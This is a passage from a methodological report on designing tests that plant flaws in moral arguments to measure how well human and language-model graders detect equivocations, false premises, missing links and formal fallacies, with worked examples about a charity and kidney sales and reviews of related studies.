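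The shares are rough estimates. If readers find 60 flaws and 30 are missing links, the estimated share is 50%, give or take about 13 percentage points. That would show that missing links are common, but it wouldn't justify making them exactly half of the set.

### What is known about language models' errors

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, studied the logical mistakes of 38 language models. Their problems have nothing to do with morality. They started from a psychological theory on which people reason by keeping several alternatives in mind and dropping those that seem not to fit new information. Dropping one too early produces predictable fallacies. For example:

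1. She is quiet and clever, or tall and athletic.
2. She is quiet.
3. Therefore she is clever.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a woman can be tall, athletic and quiet without being clever. A computer program generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacious answer, and the team asked each model what, if anything, followed.

On average, the models gave a logically correct answer 40.6% of the time. Models that users rate more highly did no better, but a larger share of their wrong answers were the fallacies that the theory predicts for people. The rank correlation between rating and this share was 0.360 (0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings agree exactly).

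The correlation is modest, and because every problem was designed to provoke a fallacy, the result doesn't show how often models commit one in ordinary writing. The models also date from spring 2025 or earlier. Still, if the pattern extends to moral justifications, stronger models' errors will increasingly be ones that human graders are prone to make themselves, and people may find those especially hard to see. The pattern is easy to reproduce in a moral argument.

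1. Either the donor was over sixty and the ward was understaffed, or the donor smoked and the surgeon was careless.
2. The donor was over sixty.
3. Therefore the ward was understaffed, and the hospital ought to hire more nurses.

Many collections of fallacies would list this error under another name or leave it out. A tester who starts from the errors graders will meet is more likely to include it.

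The other study deals with morality directly but doesn't count flaws. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models and collected more than 600 responses. Language models then sorted the responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment to universal ethical principles. They placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with the paper's figure of about 20% for people.

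Kasat and colleagues suspect that models learn in training how mature moral reasoning sounds without learning to reason that way. Their most relevant evidence is that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices the team associated with lower stages. The gap was largest in three mid-sized models, including gpt-oss-120b, the judge in MoReBench. If a model's reasons don't support its choice, that is a natural flaw, close to what this report calls a missing link. But Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not their choices. A person at any stage can decide for or against stealing a drug to save a dying wife, so a mismatch between the stages assigned to a model's reasons and its choice needn't mean that the reasons fail to support the choice.

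No human checked the ratings, as Kasat and colleagues acknowledge. Their results also give some reason to worry about the judges. Responses with denser meaning and more complex sentences tended to get higher stages, while coherence made no significant difference once the analysis included the other measures. This pattern fits their suspicion about the models, but it would fit equally well if the judges were responding to style.

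Neither study shows what share of models' moral justifications contain an equivocation or a false premise. To find out, someone has to do the counting described above on texts from the models the graders will see. Student essays need a separate count, since students may well make different mistakes.

### Weighting by frequency or by damage

Even a full count of the flaws may not show which ones matter most. Common flaws might, because graders meet them most often, but a rare flaw may ruin an argument that a common one would only weaken slightly.

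The damage a flaw does is harder to measure than how often it occurs. One method is to show people a text with a natural flaw, explain the flaw, and ask them to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly the reasons support the verdict. They then rate a repaired version, and the average increase measures the damage. The flaw has to be explained because readers who overlook it will report that it did no harm. The measurement has to use natural flaws because planted flaws are all deliberately placed where the argument depends on them, so they all do severe damage.

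The table shows how the choice can change which grader looks better. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of flaw | Share of natural flaws | Damage | Hit rate, grader A | Hit rate, grader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing link | 50% | 2 | 50% | 80% |
| False empirical premise | 25% | 8 | 90% | 50% |
| Equivocation | 15% | 5 | 40% | 60% |
| Formal fallacy | 10% | 5 | 80% | 50% |

A simple average of the four rates gives A 65% and B 60%. Weighting the rates by each kind's frequency puts B ahead, 66.5% to 61.5%. Weighting them by each kind's frequency times its damage puts A ahead again, 71% to 59%.

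Which of these hit rates to use depends on the purpose. A teacher who wants to know how many mistakes a grader will miss in a pile of essays should weight by frequency. A hospital ethics committee that fears acting on a ruined argument has more reason to weight by damage. Since others will have different purposes, it makes sense to plant equal numbers of each kind of flaw, report the hit rate for each, and apply the weights afterwards. Equal numbers also help with rare flaws. In a set of 60 flaws that matched the natural shares, only six would be formal fallacies, too few for a useful estimate.

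The tester should choose the main weighting before seeing any results, because anyone who sells grader A would be tempted to pick the weighting in the table that favors it.

### Steps of difficulty

Some flaws can be much harder to catch than others of the same kind. The false claim that kidney donors need dialysis for life is easy to catch, but the false claim that a donor's remaining kidney takes over none of the lost one's work is probably harder. An equivocation on "responsible" is easier to see when the two uses are in neighbouring sentences than when they are a page apart.

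If every flaw is easy, good and mediocre graders will both score near 100%, and if every flaw is very hard, both will score near zero. Including flaws of several difficulty levels avoids this and shows where a grader begins to fail.

A pilot test measures a flaw's difficulty better than the tester's own judgment, because the tester already knows where the flaw is. A panel of people who resemble the intended graders reads the flawed versions, mixed with clean ones, and the tester sorts the flaws by how many panelists catch them. A flaw might count as hard if at most 30% catch it, easy if at least 70% do, and medium in between. If nobody catches a flaw, the tester should recheck the answer key before calling it hard, because it may not be a real flaw.

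Small panels put many flaws in the wrong difficulty group. If each reader has an even chance of catching a flaw, it belongs in the medium group. With ten readers, there is a 17% chance that three or fewer will catch it, which would put it in the hard group. With twenty readers, the chance of the same mistake is about 6%.

How hard a flaw is to detect depends on the final text of the argument, so any rewriting calls for another pilot. Richardson and colleagues found that reversing the order of the premises corrected half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacious answers and 68% of GPT-4.5's. Their models were solving problems rather than grading arguments, but a grader could be just as sensitive to order.

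A flaw that is hard for people to spot may be easy for a language model, which has read more about the subject than most panelists have. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) gives limited support for using one difficulty ranking for both, because it found that models were less confident on the problems that took people longer. Current models are very different from those, so a test of both kinds of grader needs a pilot panel of each. Where the panels disagree, the tester can sort flaws by the human results and report the models' results beside them. No one on the human panel should take part in the main test, and the model panel should exclude the models being tested and their earlier versions.

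### Two ways to choose badly

Textbooks are the easiest source of flaws, but a test set made only from textbook fallacies will tend to inflate the hit rate. Many graders have studied these fallacies, often in nearly the same words, and language models have presumably read the textbooks. Richardson and colleagues guarded against such familiarity by setting their problems in invented scenes, such as an alchemist's laboratory where cosmic dust is "transmuting". Suppose a grader catches 95% of textbook fallacies and 50% of other flaws, and textbook fallacies make up a tenth of natural errors. It would catch about 55% of natural errors, but 95% of the flaws in a test made only from textbook fallacies.

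Testers who know about this problem can make the opposite error. To make the test harder, they try their flaws on a pilot grader and keep only the ones it misses. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and the grader has a 90% chance of catching each flaw in one half and a 30% chance of catching each flaw in the other. Its real hit rate is 60%. It will miss about 5 flaws in the first half and 35 in the second, so the tester keeps about 40. An equally good grader will then catch about 15 of those 40, or 37.5%.

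The problem is worse if the graders being tested include the pilot grader or a closely related model. A pilot grader that gives the same response every time would score zero on the flaws it had already missed. Another grader, no better overall but with quite different weak spots, might score near its usual rate. The test would then rank the second grader higher only because the first was used to select the flaws.

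In software testing, ten people wrote bugs by hand for a well-known collection of seven small programs and tried to make them realistic. The collection's makers then discarded about 38% of the bugs because too many tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to catch. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, later ran 5,000 random sets of tests on each program. On average, the percentage of handwritten bugs that the sets caught was 22 points lower than the percentage they caught of computer-generated bugs in the same programs.

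For comparison, Andrews and colleagues had an eighth program, from the European Space Agency, with 38 real bugs. Its tests did equally well on real and generated bugs, with medians of 76% and 75%. They concluded that the handwritten bugs in the other programs had been unrealistically hard to catch. One program is weak evidence, especially as it was more than ten times the size of any of the others. They also considered whether its tests were simply better, since a single test caught a real bug there 14% of the time, against 3.5% for the handwritten bugs elsewhere. But better tests should also have made its generated bugs easier to catch, and those were no easier than the generated bugs in the other programs.

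### Whether planted flaws can stand for real ones

Even a well-chosen set of planted flaws is artificial, because a tester who puts a flaw into a sound-looking paragraph is doing something different from a writer who gets confused. The closest thing to a theory of when this difference matters comes from mutation testing, the method that produced the generated bugs above.

A mutation tester makes many copies of a computer program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted statement or "greater than" in place of "less than". The tester then runs the program's tests on the mutants and counts how many the tests expose. In a planted-flaw test, the graders correspond to the program's tests and the flawed versions to the mutants.

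The method relies on the coupling effect. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed that tests that uncover simple errors often also uncover much more complex ones. The method also assumes that programmers are competent. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues wrote that a competent programmer's incorrect program is still "close" to a correct one. If both ideas hold, catching small planted errors is good evidence that a grader can catch real ones.

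Just and colleagues checked the coupling effect with their 357 real bugs and 230,000 mutants. For each bug, they took the programmers' existing tests, which had missed it, and added a test that exposed it. If the enlarged set also exposed mutants that the old one had missed, they counted the bug as coupled to those mutants. They found that 73% of the bugs were coupled to mutants. Another 32 bugs would have needed stronger or new kinds of mutant. The team could suggest no suitable mutants for the remaining 63, about 17%, and in 37 of those the programmer had to rewrite or modify the algorithm.

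Later work was less encouraging. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) pointed out that larger sets of tests catch more mutants and more real bugs. When they compared sets of equal size, catching mutants correlated only weakly with catching real bugs. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real bugs. Still, the sets that caught the most mutants found significantly more real bugs than random sets of the same size.

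Differences in how many objections graders raise would cause the same confusion. A grader who lists ten objections to every text will catch more planted flaws and more natural ones than a grader who lists two, so the two skills will seem related even if the number of objections is all that connects them. Evidence for a coupling effect in prose would have to come from graders who raise about the same number.

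Coupling is also likely to be weaker in prose. A test runs the program, so it can detect any error that changes the result. A grader doesn't run an argument. It may notice a planted flaw because one sentence fits badly with those around it, which is little help in finding an error that the writer believed and built everything else around. The assumption of competence is doubtful too. Some justifications are one sentence away from a good argument, but others take the wrong approach from the start, like the 37 bugs that needed a new or modified algorithm. Single-sentence planted flaws cannot represent those.

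Graders can also learn which kinds of flaw to expect. According to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), developers who regularly saw mutants began to write stronger tests in anticipation of them. Graders who know they are looking for one of four kinds of flaw may likewise get better at finding those four, but nobody knows whether they would also get better at finding others.

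A tester can check whether planted flaws stand for real errors by including some natural flaws. Just and colleagues recreated each real bug by starting with the repaired program and undoing the repair. A tester could do the same with a justification whose author corrected a mistake after criticism. The corrected text would be the clean version, and putting the mistake back would make the flawed one. If the graders who do best on the planted flaws also do best on these, at similar false-alarm rates, the planted flaws are a good substitute for natural ones. Such corrections may be hard to find, and they include only mistakes that somebody noticed, so the tester should report these results separately from the main hit rate.

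### A plan with 24 cells

A modest test might use four kinds of flaw, three levels of difficulty and two opposed verdicts. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, or cells, and the tester writes the same number of matched pairs for each.

The set includes arguments for opposing verdicts because graders may look harder for mistakes in arguments they dislike. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that models were more confident when a conclusion agreed with ordinary beliefs than when it violated them. If every argument with an equivocation favored forbidding kidney sales and every argument with a false premise favored allowing them, a grader's political leaning would look like skill at spotting one kind of flaw. Pairing each kind of flaw with both verdicts separates political leaning from skill. The table gives one example of each kind.

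| Kind of flaw | In an argument for forbidding kidney sales | In an argument for allowing them |
|---|---|---|
| Missing link | Most sellers would be poor, so a market would pressure poor people into harming their health. | More people would offer kidneys for money, so more patients would receive one. |
| False empirical premise | Anyone who sells a kidney needs dialysis for life. | Nobody has ever died from giving up a kidney. |
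| Equivocation | A market would exploit kidneys that now go unused, and exploitation is wrong. | People show an interest in selling, so selling is in their interest. |
| Formal fallacy | If a trade is coercive, its sellers are poor. Kidney sellers are poor. So the trade is coercive. | If a trade is fair, both sides agree to it. Both sides agree to a kidney sale. So the sale is fair. |

The second missing link is usable because opponents of a market dispute the unstated premise that unpaid donors would go on giving. A full set should cover several moral questions besides kidney sales, with arguments for both verdicts on each. Otherwise the result may depend on how much a grader knows about transplants.

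With five pairs in each cell, the set has 120 pairs. If a grader catches about half the flaws, the overall hit rate would be accurate to within roughly 9 percentage points, the rate for one verdict to within 13, and the rate for one kind to within 18. Five pairs are far too few to draw conclusions about a single cell, and the cells are there to keep the set balanced.

A simple average over the cells assumes that a third of all errors are hard, which is unlikely to match any real population. If the pilot panel grades the natural flaws from the first stage along with the planted ones, its grades can provide a better estimate of the proportions, though the natural flaws will include too few of the hardest errors.

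The tester should settle the plan before any grader takes the test and leave a dated copy with someone else. The plan should state the population, the four kinds, the limits for easy, medium and hard, the number of pairs in each cell, the main weighting and a rule for replacing defective pairs. Each replacement should come from the same cell, and whoever decides that a pair is defective mustn't know which graders caught its flaw. Otherwise, it is easy to find something unfair about the very pairs that a favourite grader missed.

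## Writing, polishing and checking the arguments

Every pair in the plan starts with a clean argument. In the example here, a small charity raised money for one purpose and spent it on another, and the verdict is that it must tell the donors. Writing the argument as numbered lines first helps show what the verdict depends on, and so where a flaw would undermine it.

1. Whenever donors have an interest in a decision and telling them about it costs little, a charity must tell them.
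2. These donors have an interest in the decision to redirect their gifts.
3. Telling them about it costs little.
4. Therefore the charity must tell them that it redirected their gifts.

In line 1, "interest" means a stake, as when tenants have an interest in the sale of their building even if the subject bores them. The tester then rewrites the lines as the kind of prose that graders will read.

> Last spring 4,000 people gave a small charity £3 each towards a new roof for a village school. The council then paid for the roof, and the charity spent the £12,000 on a flooded clinic. Must it tell the donors? A charity must tell donors about a decision whenever they have an interest in it, as tenants have in the sale of their building, and telling them costs little. Preferring one project to another does not give a donor such an interest. These donors have an interest in the decision to redirect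 their gifts. The charity promised them that every pound would go to the roof, and it broke that promise. Telling them costs little because, although the charity has only their postal addresses, a local firm has offered to print and post the letters free of charge. The charity must therefore tell the donors that it redirected their gifts, even though some will be glad about the clinic and some will never open the envelope.

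Lines 2 and 3 each have exactly one reason, so if a tester spoils that reason, nothing else in the argument supports the verdict. Many people would reject line 1, but the argument still counts as clean.

### Three flaws in one argument

Each flawed version changes one passage and leaves the rest alone, including the conclusion.

| Planted flaw | Clean version | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation on "interest" | The charity promised them that every pound would go to the roof, and it broke that promise. | Most of them follow the charity closely, and dozens have written in to ask about the roof. |
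| Affirmed consequent | Whenever donors have an interest in a decision, as tenants have in the sale of their building, and telling them costs little, a charity must tell them. That is all it takes. | Whenever a charity must tell donors about a decision, they have an interest in it, as tenants have in the sale of their building, and telling them costs little. That is the least it takes. |
| False empirical premise | ... but a local firm has offered to print and post the letters free of charge. | ... but Royal Mail carries registered charities' letters to their donors free of charge. |

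The equivocation is on "interest", which means a stake in line 1 and curiosity in line 2. If it means a stake throughout, line 2 has no support, because following a charity closely doesn't give anyone a stake in its decisions. If it means curiosity throughout, line 1 obliges the charity to answer any donor who is curious about even trivial matters. Two other parts of the text block generous readings that would remove the flaw. Without the comparison with tenants, a reader who believes in openness might accept line 1 in the curiosity sense. A reader could also reply that anyone who gives to a roof appeal has a stake in the roof, if the text didn't include the remark about liking one project better than another.

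The affirmed-consequent flaw reverses the conditional in line 1. In the clean version, a stake and a low cost are enough to create the duty. In the flawed version, the duty always comes with a stake and a low cost, so finding both doesn't establish the duty. Some readers will mentally switch the conditional back, so the flawed version includes "That is the least it takes" to prevent this.

As a counterexample for the answer key, suppose all the donors had ticked a box asking the charity never to write to them. They would still have a stake and the letters would still be free, but most people would say that the charity could leave them alone. This case unavoidably counts against line 1 of the clean version too, because any case with a stake, a low cost and no duty is an exception to that line. A grader who raises it against the clean version is disputing a moral premise, and the tester should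 decide before the test not to count this as reporting a flaw.

Royal Mail does charge charities for postage, although it carries some items for blind people free. At about £1 a letter, writing to 4,000 donors would cost a third of what they gave. The false claim has to concern the real postal service, because nobody can check facts about an invented charity. It also has to understate the cost, because exaggerating it would weaken the case for telling the donors, and correcting the mistake would then make the argument stronger.

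### Polishing both versions

Drafts like these are plain, and a careful reader can notice where the tester has closed loopholes. Since graders mostly see smoother text, a language model polishes both versions. It gets the same instruction for each, in separate sessions, such as "Polish the wording of this text. Keep every claim, the order of the claims and the length." The tester then compares the results and, wherever they differ outside the planted passage, uses one wording in both. Polishing only the clean version and then pasting in the flaw would be quicker, but the style of the planted sentence might stand out, and a grader could spot it without following the argument.

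The planted passages have to match each other in length, tone and hedging (the use of words like "perhaps" and "may" to weaken a claim). In the table above, the passages in each pair differ by at most three words, and none contains hedging.

Hedging alone can change a grader's score. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite paragraphs from computer science papers to address a reviewer's likely concerns. A different model then deleted only the unsupported qualifications that the rewriting had added. Across 144 pairs, two AI reviewers scored the trimmed versions 0.82 points lower on a ten-point scale. Some of that drop may reflect lost content, since scores fell further where more was cut.

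The evidence from moral reasoning points the other way. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, asked nine models to justify their verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas and then answer critical questions about those justifications. Two of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also judged all the answers, including their own. Answers that failed tended to hedge more, while length made little difference. This is only a correlation, and a model with a poor defence may hedge more. But a tester who can't predict whether hedges will help or hurt a text should give both versions the same number.

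Even perfectly matched texts won't get identical scores. In Alexander (2026), *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, the same model marked the same project three times, and its marks differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. A gap of 3 points between a clean and a flawed version therefore means little until the grader has scored each several times. Alexander also found that models marked their own projects about 9 points higher than other models did. If a model similarly overrates prose it polished, the effect should largely cancel between the clean and flawed versions, because it polished both. But it would still skew comparisons between that model and other graders, so the polishing model shouldn't be one of the graders.

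### When the polishing removes the flaw

A language model may well correct a bad argument while tidying the prose. It could correct the reversed rule, or change the Royal Mail claim to "carries charities' letters at a reduced rate". It could replace "have an interest in" with "are interested in", which leaves the equivocation in place but makes it much easier to see. None of these edits would look odd to someone reading only the polished text.

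The wording of the instruction strongly affects how much a model softens claims. Liao and colleagues tested models on 77 paragraphs from 20 papers that predate ChatGPT. Models asked only to polish softened 3% to 11% of the claims. Models asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, or one that addressed a reviewer's concerns, softened 14% to 33%. Asking for scientific accuracy, without mentioning reviewers, also made models add many qualifications. A tester who wants the flaw to survive shouldn't ask for a text that is "convincing", "rigorous" or "accurate".

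Much of that softening was good editing. Two PhD students compared rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the full papers. In all 20 cases where both thought a claim was overstated or contradicted by the evidence, they also agreed that the model was right to change it. An editor that reliable would ruin a planted-flaw test by correcting the flaws. Polishing alone is safer, but the charity argument makes about ten claims, so softening even 3% to 11% of claims could mean one softened claim in every few texts.

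Polishing can also add a flaw. A model might try to strengthen the last paragraph of the clean version with "Donors who find out for themselves never give again", a false claim that the key doesn't list. It might also lose a premise by merging two sentences. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of models rewriting arguments, found that the number of premises fell in all five collections of texts. The rewritten arguments scored higher for coherence and persuasiveness, but some of their weak parts remained.

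Checking for such changes takes three steps.

1. Software compares the two polished versions word by word. Any difference outside the planted passage is a mistake.
2. The tester confirms that the passage recorded in the answer key still appears word for word in the flawed version.
3. Two people list the claims in each unpolished draft and mark what became of every claim. Liao and colleagues' labels work well for this: kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to certain cases, retracted or dropped. Every claim should come out as "kept".

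The third step needs people, because when Liao and colleagues had models do the tracking, the models agreed poorly about which claims a rewrite had retracted. People disagree too. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), models rewrote claims with an added instruction to preserve their meaning. The annotators agreed that the meaning seldom changed, but not on which claims' meanings had changed. If either person doubts a sentence, the tester can restore the unpolished wording in both versions, though the sentence will be slightly clumsy.

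### Blind checkers and the answer key

The tester already knows where the flaw is and what the argument was supposed to mean, so other people have to confirm both. Two checkers who know how to analyse arguments and had no part in writing them read each text independently, without knowing whether it is a clean or a flawed version. Each writes out the argument in numbered lines, as at the start of this section, and notes any step that fails or any statement that is false.

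No checker should see two versions of the same argument, because the changed passage would be obvious. The charity argument has four versions, so it needs eight checkers, two for each version. The same eight can check the whole set if each reads one version of every argument.

The tester then shows the two checkers the answer key. A pair stays in the set only if both agree that the planted flaw is real, that the verdict depends on it, and that no fair reading of the words removes it. The checkers don't need to have found the flaw on their own, because dropping every flaw they missed would leave only the easy ones.

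The reconstructions are most useful when they contain mistakes. If a checker's numbered lines for the version with the equivocation include "Anyone who gives to an appeal has a stake in it", she has repaired the argument without noticing, and graders will do the same. If both checkers of a clean version leave out the line about cost, the prose probably makes it too hard to notice.

Checks of this kind find defects. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), a program planted wrong numbers in worked solutions, and the researchers removed by hand the cases where the answer didn't depend on the number or the error was in the wrong place. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two models insert errors into research papers, and people who checked the errors rejected 6 of 59 from one model and 2 of 59 from the other.

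When checkers disagree about a pair, the tester drops it and writes another for the same cell of the 24-cell plan. In the study by Henselmans and colleagues, two judges agreed in 89.6% of cases about whether a defence had failed, and a person decided the rest. That suits a study that needs a score for every case, but in an answer key it would mean judging every grader against one person's opinion on the disputed cases. Dropping disputed pairs tilts the set towards flaws that are easy to agree on, so testers should publish how many pairs of each kind they dropped.

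The entry in the answer key for the equivocation might read like this.

- Sentence: "Most of them follow the charity closely, and dozens have written in to ask about the roof."
- Reason: The rule covers donors who have a stake in a decision. This sentence shows only that the donors are curious, so the rule doesn't apply to them.
- Accept: any report that gives this reason, whether or not it uses the word "equivocation" or quotes this exact sentence.
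- Do not accept: that donors have no right to such news, that the comparison with tenants is weak, or that the argument ignores the clinic's patients.

Without the last line, whoever marks the reports has to decide case by case whether a vague complaint about the donors counts as a hit, which leads to a lot of arguing.

### When a grader finds a flaw that the key lacks

Suppose a grader reads the clean version and objects that the letters may prompt donors to ask for their money back. The charity has already spent the money, so telling donors could cost it up to £12,000, which makes line 3 look doubtful. This is a good objection, but it counts as a false alarm because the key lists no flaw in this text. Xi and colleagues foresaw this problem and inserted their errors only into papers that had passed peer review. A tester who writes new moral arguments has only the two checkers to catch unplanned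 flaws.

The fair way to rule on the objection is to remove the grader's name and have two new checkers judge it by the same questions the first two asked about the planted flaws. If both say the flaw is real, the supposedly clean version was flawed, and the tester drops it for every grader. In this case the alleged flaw is in text that most of the versions share, so the tester would drop all the charity pairs. If the checkers reject the objection or disagree about it, it still counts as a false alarm.

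If a grader finds a real flaw that nobody planted, adding it to the key and awarding a hit would be unfair to the other graders. The key would grow wherever some grader had looked hardest, and every other grader would get a miss for an unplanted flaw. Dropping the pair also changes the scores, though less unfairly. A grader with 30 false alarms on 120 clean versions has a rate of 25%. If ten of those objections prove justified and their pairs are dropped, the rate falls to 20 in 110, or 18%. The tester should report the results with and without the dropped pairs, and should send every grader's objections to the checkers, because reviewing only a favourite's would lower only that grader's rate.

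### Arguments for the opposite verdict

The plan calls for arguments for both verdicts on each question, so the set also needs clean and flawed arguments concluding that the charity may keep quiet. This clean argument starts from the same facts about the roof and the clinic.

1. A charity must tell donors about a decision only if they have an interest in it.
2. These donors have no interest in the decision to redirect their gifts, because the school has the roof that they wanted and they would be £3 poorer either way.
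3. Therefore the charity need not tell them.

Both this argument and the first can be clean. They differ over what gives a donor a stake, which is a broken promise in the first and a loss in the second.

The flaws can be mirrored too. For the equivocation, the reason in line 2 becomes "because hardly any of them follow the charity, and not one has written in to ask about the roof", which treats donors who aren't curious as if they had no stake. For affirming the consequent, line 1 becomes "Whenever a charity need not tell donors about a decision, they have no interest in it." The false claim about cost now has to overstate the cost, for example by saying that the law makes charities send such news by recorded delivery. This flaw needs its own clean version for comparison, because the argument above doesn't mention cost.

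Unless flaws and verdicts are crossed in this way, a grader's bias can distort its score. Suppose a grader looks harder at arguments for a verdict it dislikes. It catches 80% of the planted flaws in those arguments and raises false alarms on 30% of the clean versions. For arguments supporting the verdict it likes, the figures are 40% and 10%. If all the flawed arguments in the set support the disliked verdict and all the clean ones support the liked verdict, the grader scores 80% hits and 10% false alarms and looks excellent. If the set is the other way round, it scores 40% and 30% and looks nearly useless. If both verdicts are equally represented among the flawed and the clean arguments, it scores 60% and 20%, and the separate figures for each verdict reveal the bias.

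### Generating flaws from logical rules

Planting flaws by hand is slow. *Socrates or Smartypants* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), presented at AAAI, a large AI conference, describes SmartyPat, a program that automates much of the work. SmartyPat's fallacies are single sentences about everyday matters, so the evidence for using it on moral arguments is indirect.

They started with natural flaws from a Reddit forum where people ask deliberately silly science questions, such as why meteors always land in craters. They read the 2,500 most popular posts, kept 502 and labelled each with one or more of 14 fallacies. By their estimate, this would take one person about 63 hours. False premises, equivocations and false analogies made up almost 80% of the labels, and the three rarest fallacies made up less than 2%.

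To get a balanced set, Xu and colleagues wrote rules for 11 of the fallacies in Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from stated facts. One of the rules covers affirming the consequent, which they call improper transposition.

1. A leads to B. (Rain makes the ground wet.)
2. Something else, X, also leads to B. (Sprinklers make the ground wet.)
3. A doesn't lead to X, and X doesn't lead to A.
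4. Anyone who then argues from B to A commits the fallacy. (The ground is wet, so it rained.)

An answer key needs a counterexample like the sprinklers, and the rule guarantees that one exists. Given each rule and some sample facts, the language model Claude 3.7 wrote new sets of facts to fit the rule. Prolog kept the sets that satisfied it, and the model turned them into fluent sentences, 20 for each fallacy.

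Another model, GPT-4o, then scored from 0 to 3 how well each sentence showed the intended fallacy. SmartyPat's averages for the 11 fallacies ranged from 2.83 to 3.00. When Claude 3.7 wrote fallacies directly from definitions and examples, the averages ranged from 1.78 to 2.60, with only 1.85 for affirming the consequent. The averages rose slightly, to between 1.88 and 2.63, when the model wrote its own Prolog rules. Asking the model directly worked well enough for equivocation, so the team wrote no rule for it. A tester could reasonably ask a model to draft equivocations on "interest", but many of its attempts at affirming the consequent would probably fail. People also annotated the SmartyPat sentences, with good agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.77).

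For the detection test, Xu and colleagues mixed the fallacies with 502 sound sentences from the web and asked nine models which sentences contained a logical error. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of fallacies caught with the share of flagged sentences that really are fallacious, and reach 1 for a perfect grader. The scores ran from 0.845 to 0.934 on the Reddit posts and from 0.858 to 0.957 on the generated sentences. The models missed almost no fallacies but flagged many sound sentences. If a model caught all 502 Reddit fallacies, a score of 0.845 would mean it also flagged about 184 of the 502 sound sentences, or 37%, and a score of 0.934 would mean about 71, or 14%. For example, Claude 3.7 objected to the advice that beginners should start with a flat board as too general.

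Models that reason at length before answering tended to raise more false alarms. Xu and colleagues suspect that these models overanalyse, but the wording of the instruction may also contribute. According to the extended version of the paper, the instruction includes the words "Given sentences with logical errors" before the question of whether there is an error.

The team also matched the sound sentences to the fallacies only roughly by length. The sound sentences came from ordinary web pages, while the generated fallacies followed a "since this, therefore that" pattern. A model could have separated many of them by style alone, so the test can't show how well the models would distinguish two versions of one argument.

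The models named the right fallacy more often in the generated sentences than in the Reddit posts. Across the 11 fallacies, GPT-4o averaged 87% on the generated sentences and 41% on the posts, and the other eight models showed the same pattern. Several of these fallacies had fewer than ten Reddit posts, so the 41% is rough. Still, flaws made from a rule seem to be easier to recognise than those that people commit in ordinary writing or, as on this forum, for fun. On generated examples of affirming the consequent, scores ranged from 0% for Llama 3.1 to 95% for three of the other models. Claude 3.7 scored about 70% higher at naming fallacies in sentences it had written itself, perhaps because they were familiar.

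Prolog checks only whether the facts fit the rule, not whether they are true. One of the team's worked examples includes, as a fact, that brushing your teeth once for 14 minutes keeps them healthy for a week. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the generated labels may sometimes be wrong, and that they didn't test whether the models could explain why a sentence was fallacious. Under an answer key like the one above, a grader scores a hit only if it gives that reason.

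## Running the test and computing detection rates

Once the pairs are ready, the tester has to decide what to ask the graders. Four tasks make sense, and a grader can do well on one and badly on another.

| Task | Question | What counts as detection |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | "From 0 to 10, how well do the reasons support the conclusion?" | The flawed version scores lower than the clean one |
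| Yes or no | "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" | "Yes" to the flawed version |
| Explanation | "If the reasoning contains an error, quote the sentence and say what is wrong with it." | The report gives the reason in the answer key |
| Choice | "One of these two texts contains an error. Which one?" | The grader picks the flawed version |

### What each task measures

The quality score is the closest to real grading. A teacher marking essays, or a language model scoring benchmark answers, gets a text and some criteria but no warning that a step may be broken, so the grader has to think of checking. A grader that finds nearly every flaw when asked to look for one, but otherwise gives both versions of an argument 8 out of 10, will pass bad arguments in ordinary use. This problem shows up only in the quality scores.

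Scores alone are hard to interpret. A grader that takes off half a point may have missed the flaw and scored lower through random variation, or it may have detected the flaw and treated it as minor. A reminder to check each step might help in the first case but won't in the second. The tester can ask for a short comment with every score and check whether it mentions the planted flaw.

The drop in score can also be tiny. In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025), language models reviewed scientific papers and deliberately damaged versions of the same papers. Damaging a paper's soundness lowered its overall rating by an average of 0.07 points on a ten-point scale and its soundness score by less than 0.01 on a four-point scale.

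The yes-or-no question tells graders what to look for, so it measures whether they can find an error, not whether they would have looked for one without being asked. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people this question about moral reasoning. They had a language model write step-by-step explanations, ending in a verdict, for 400 moral situations, each with a picture and a short description. They left some explanations unaltered and planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in the others. Each person judged one explanation, and six models did a similar task.

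Of the studies of moral reasoning described so far, this one comes closest to a planted-flaw test. But each situation got either a flawed or a clean explanation, not both, so a difference between the two kinds of explanation may partly reflect differences between the situations.

A "yes" doesn't show what the grader objected to. When a clean explanation ended in the verdict that the source benchmark counts as correct, 4% of people reported an error, compared with 27% when it ended in the opposite verdict. Some of the 27% were probably objecting to the verdict.

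Asking for an explanation removes most of that doubt. It also makes the test stricter, because a person who senses that a step is wrong but can't say why is counted as missing the flaw.

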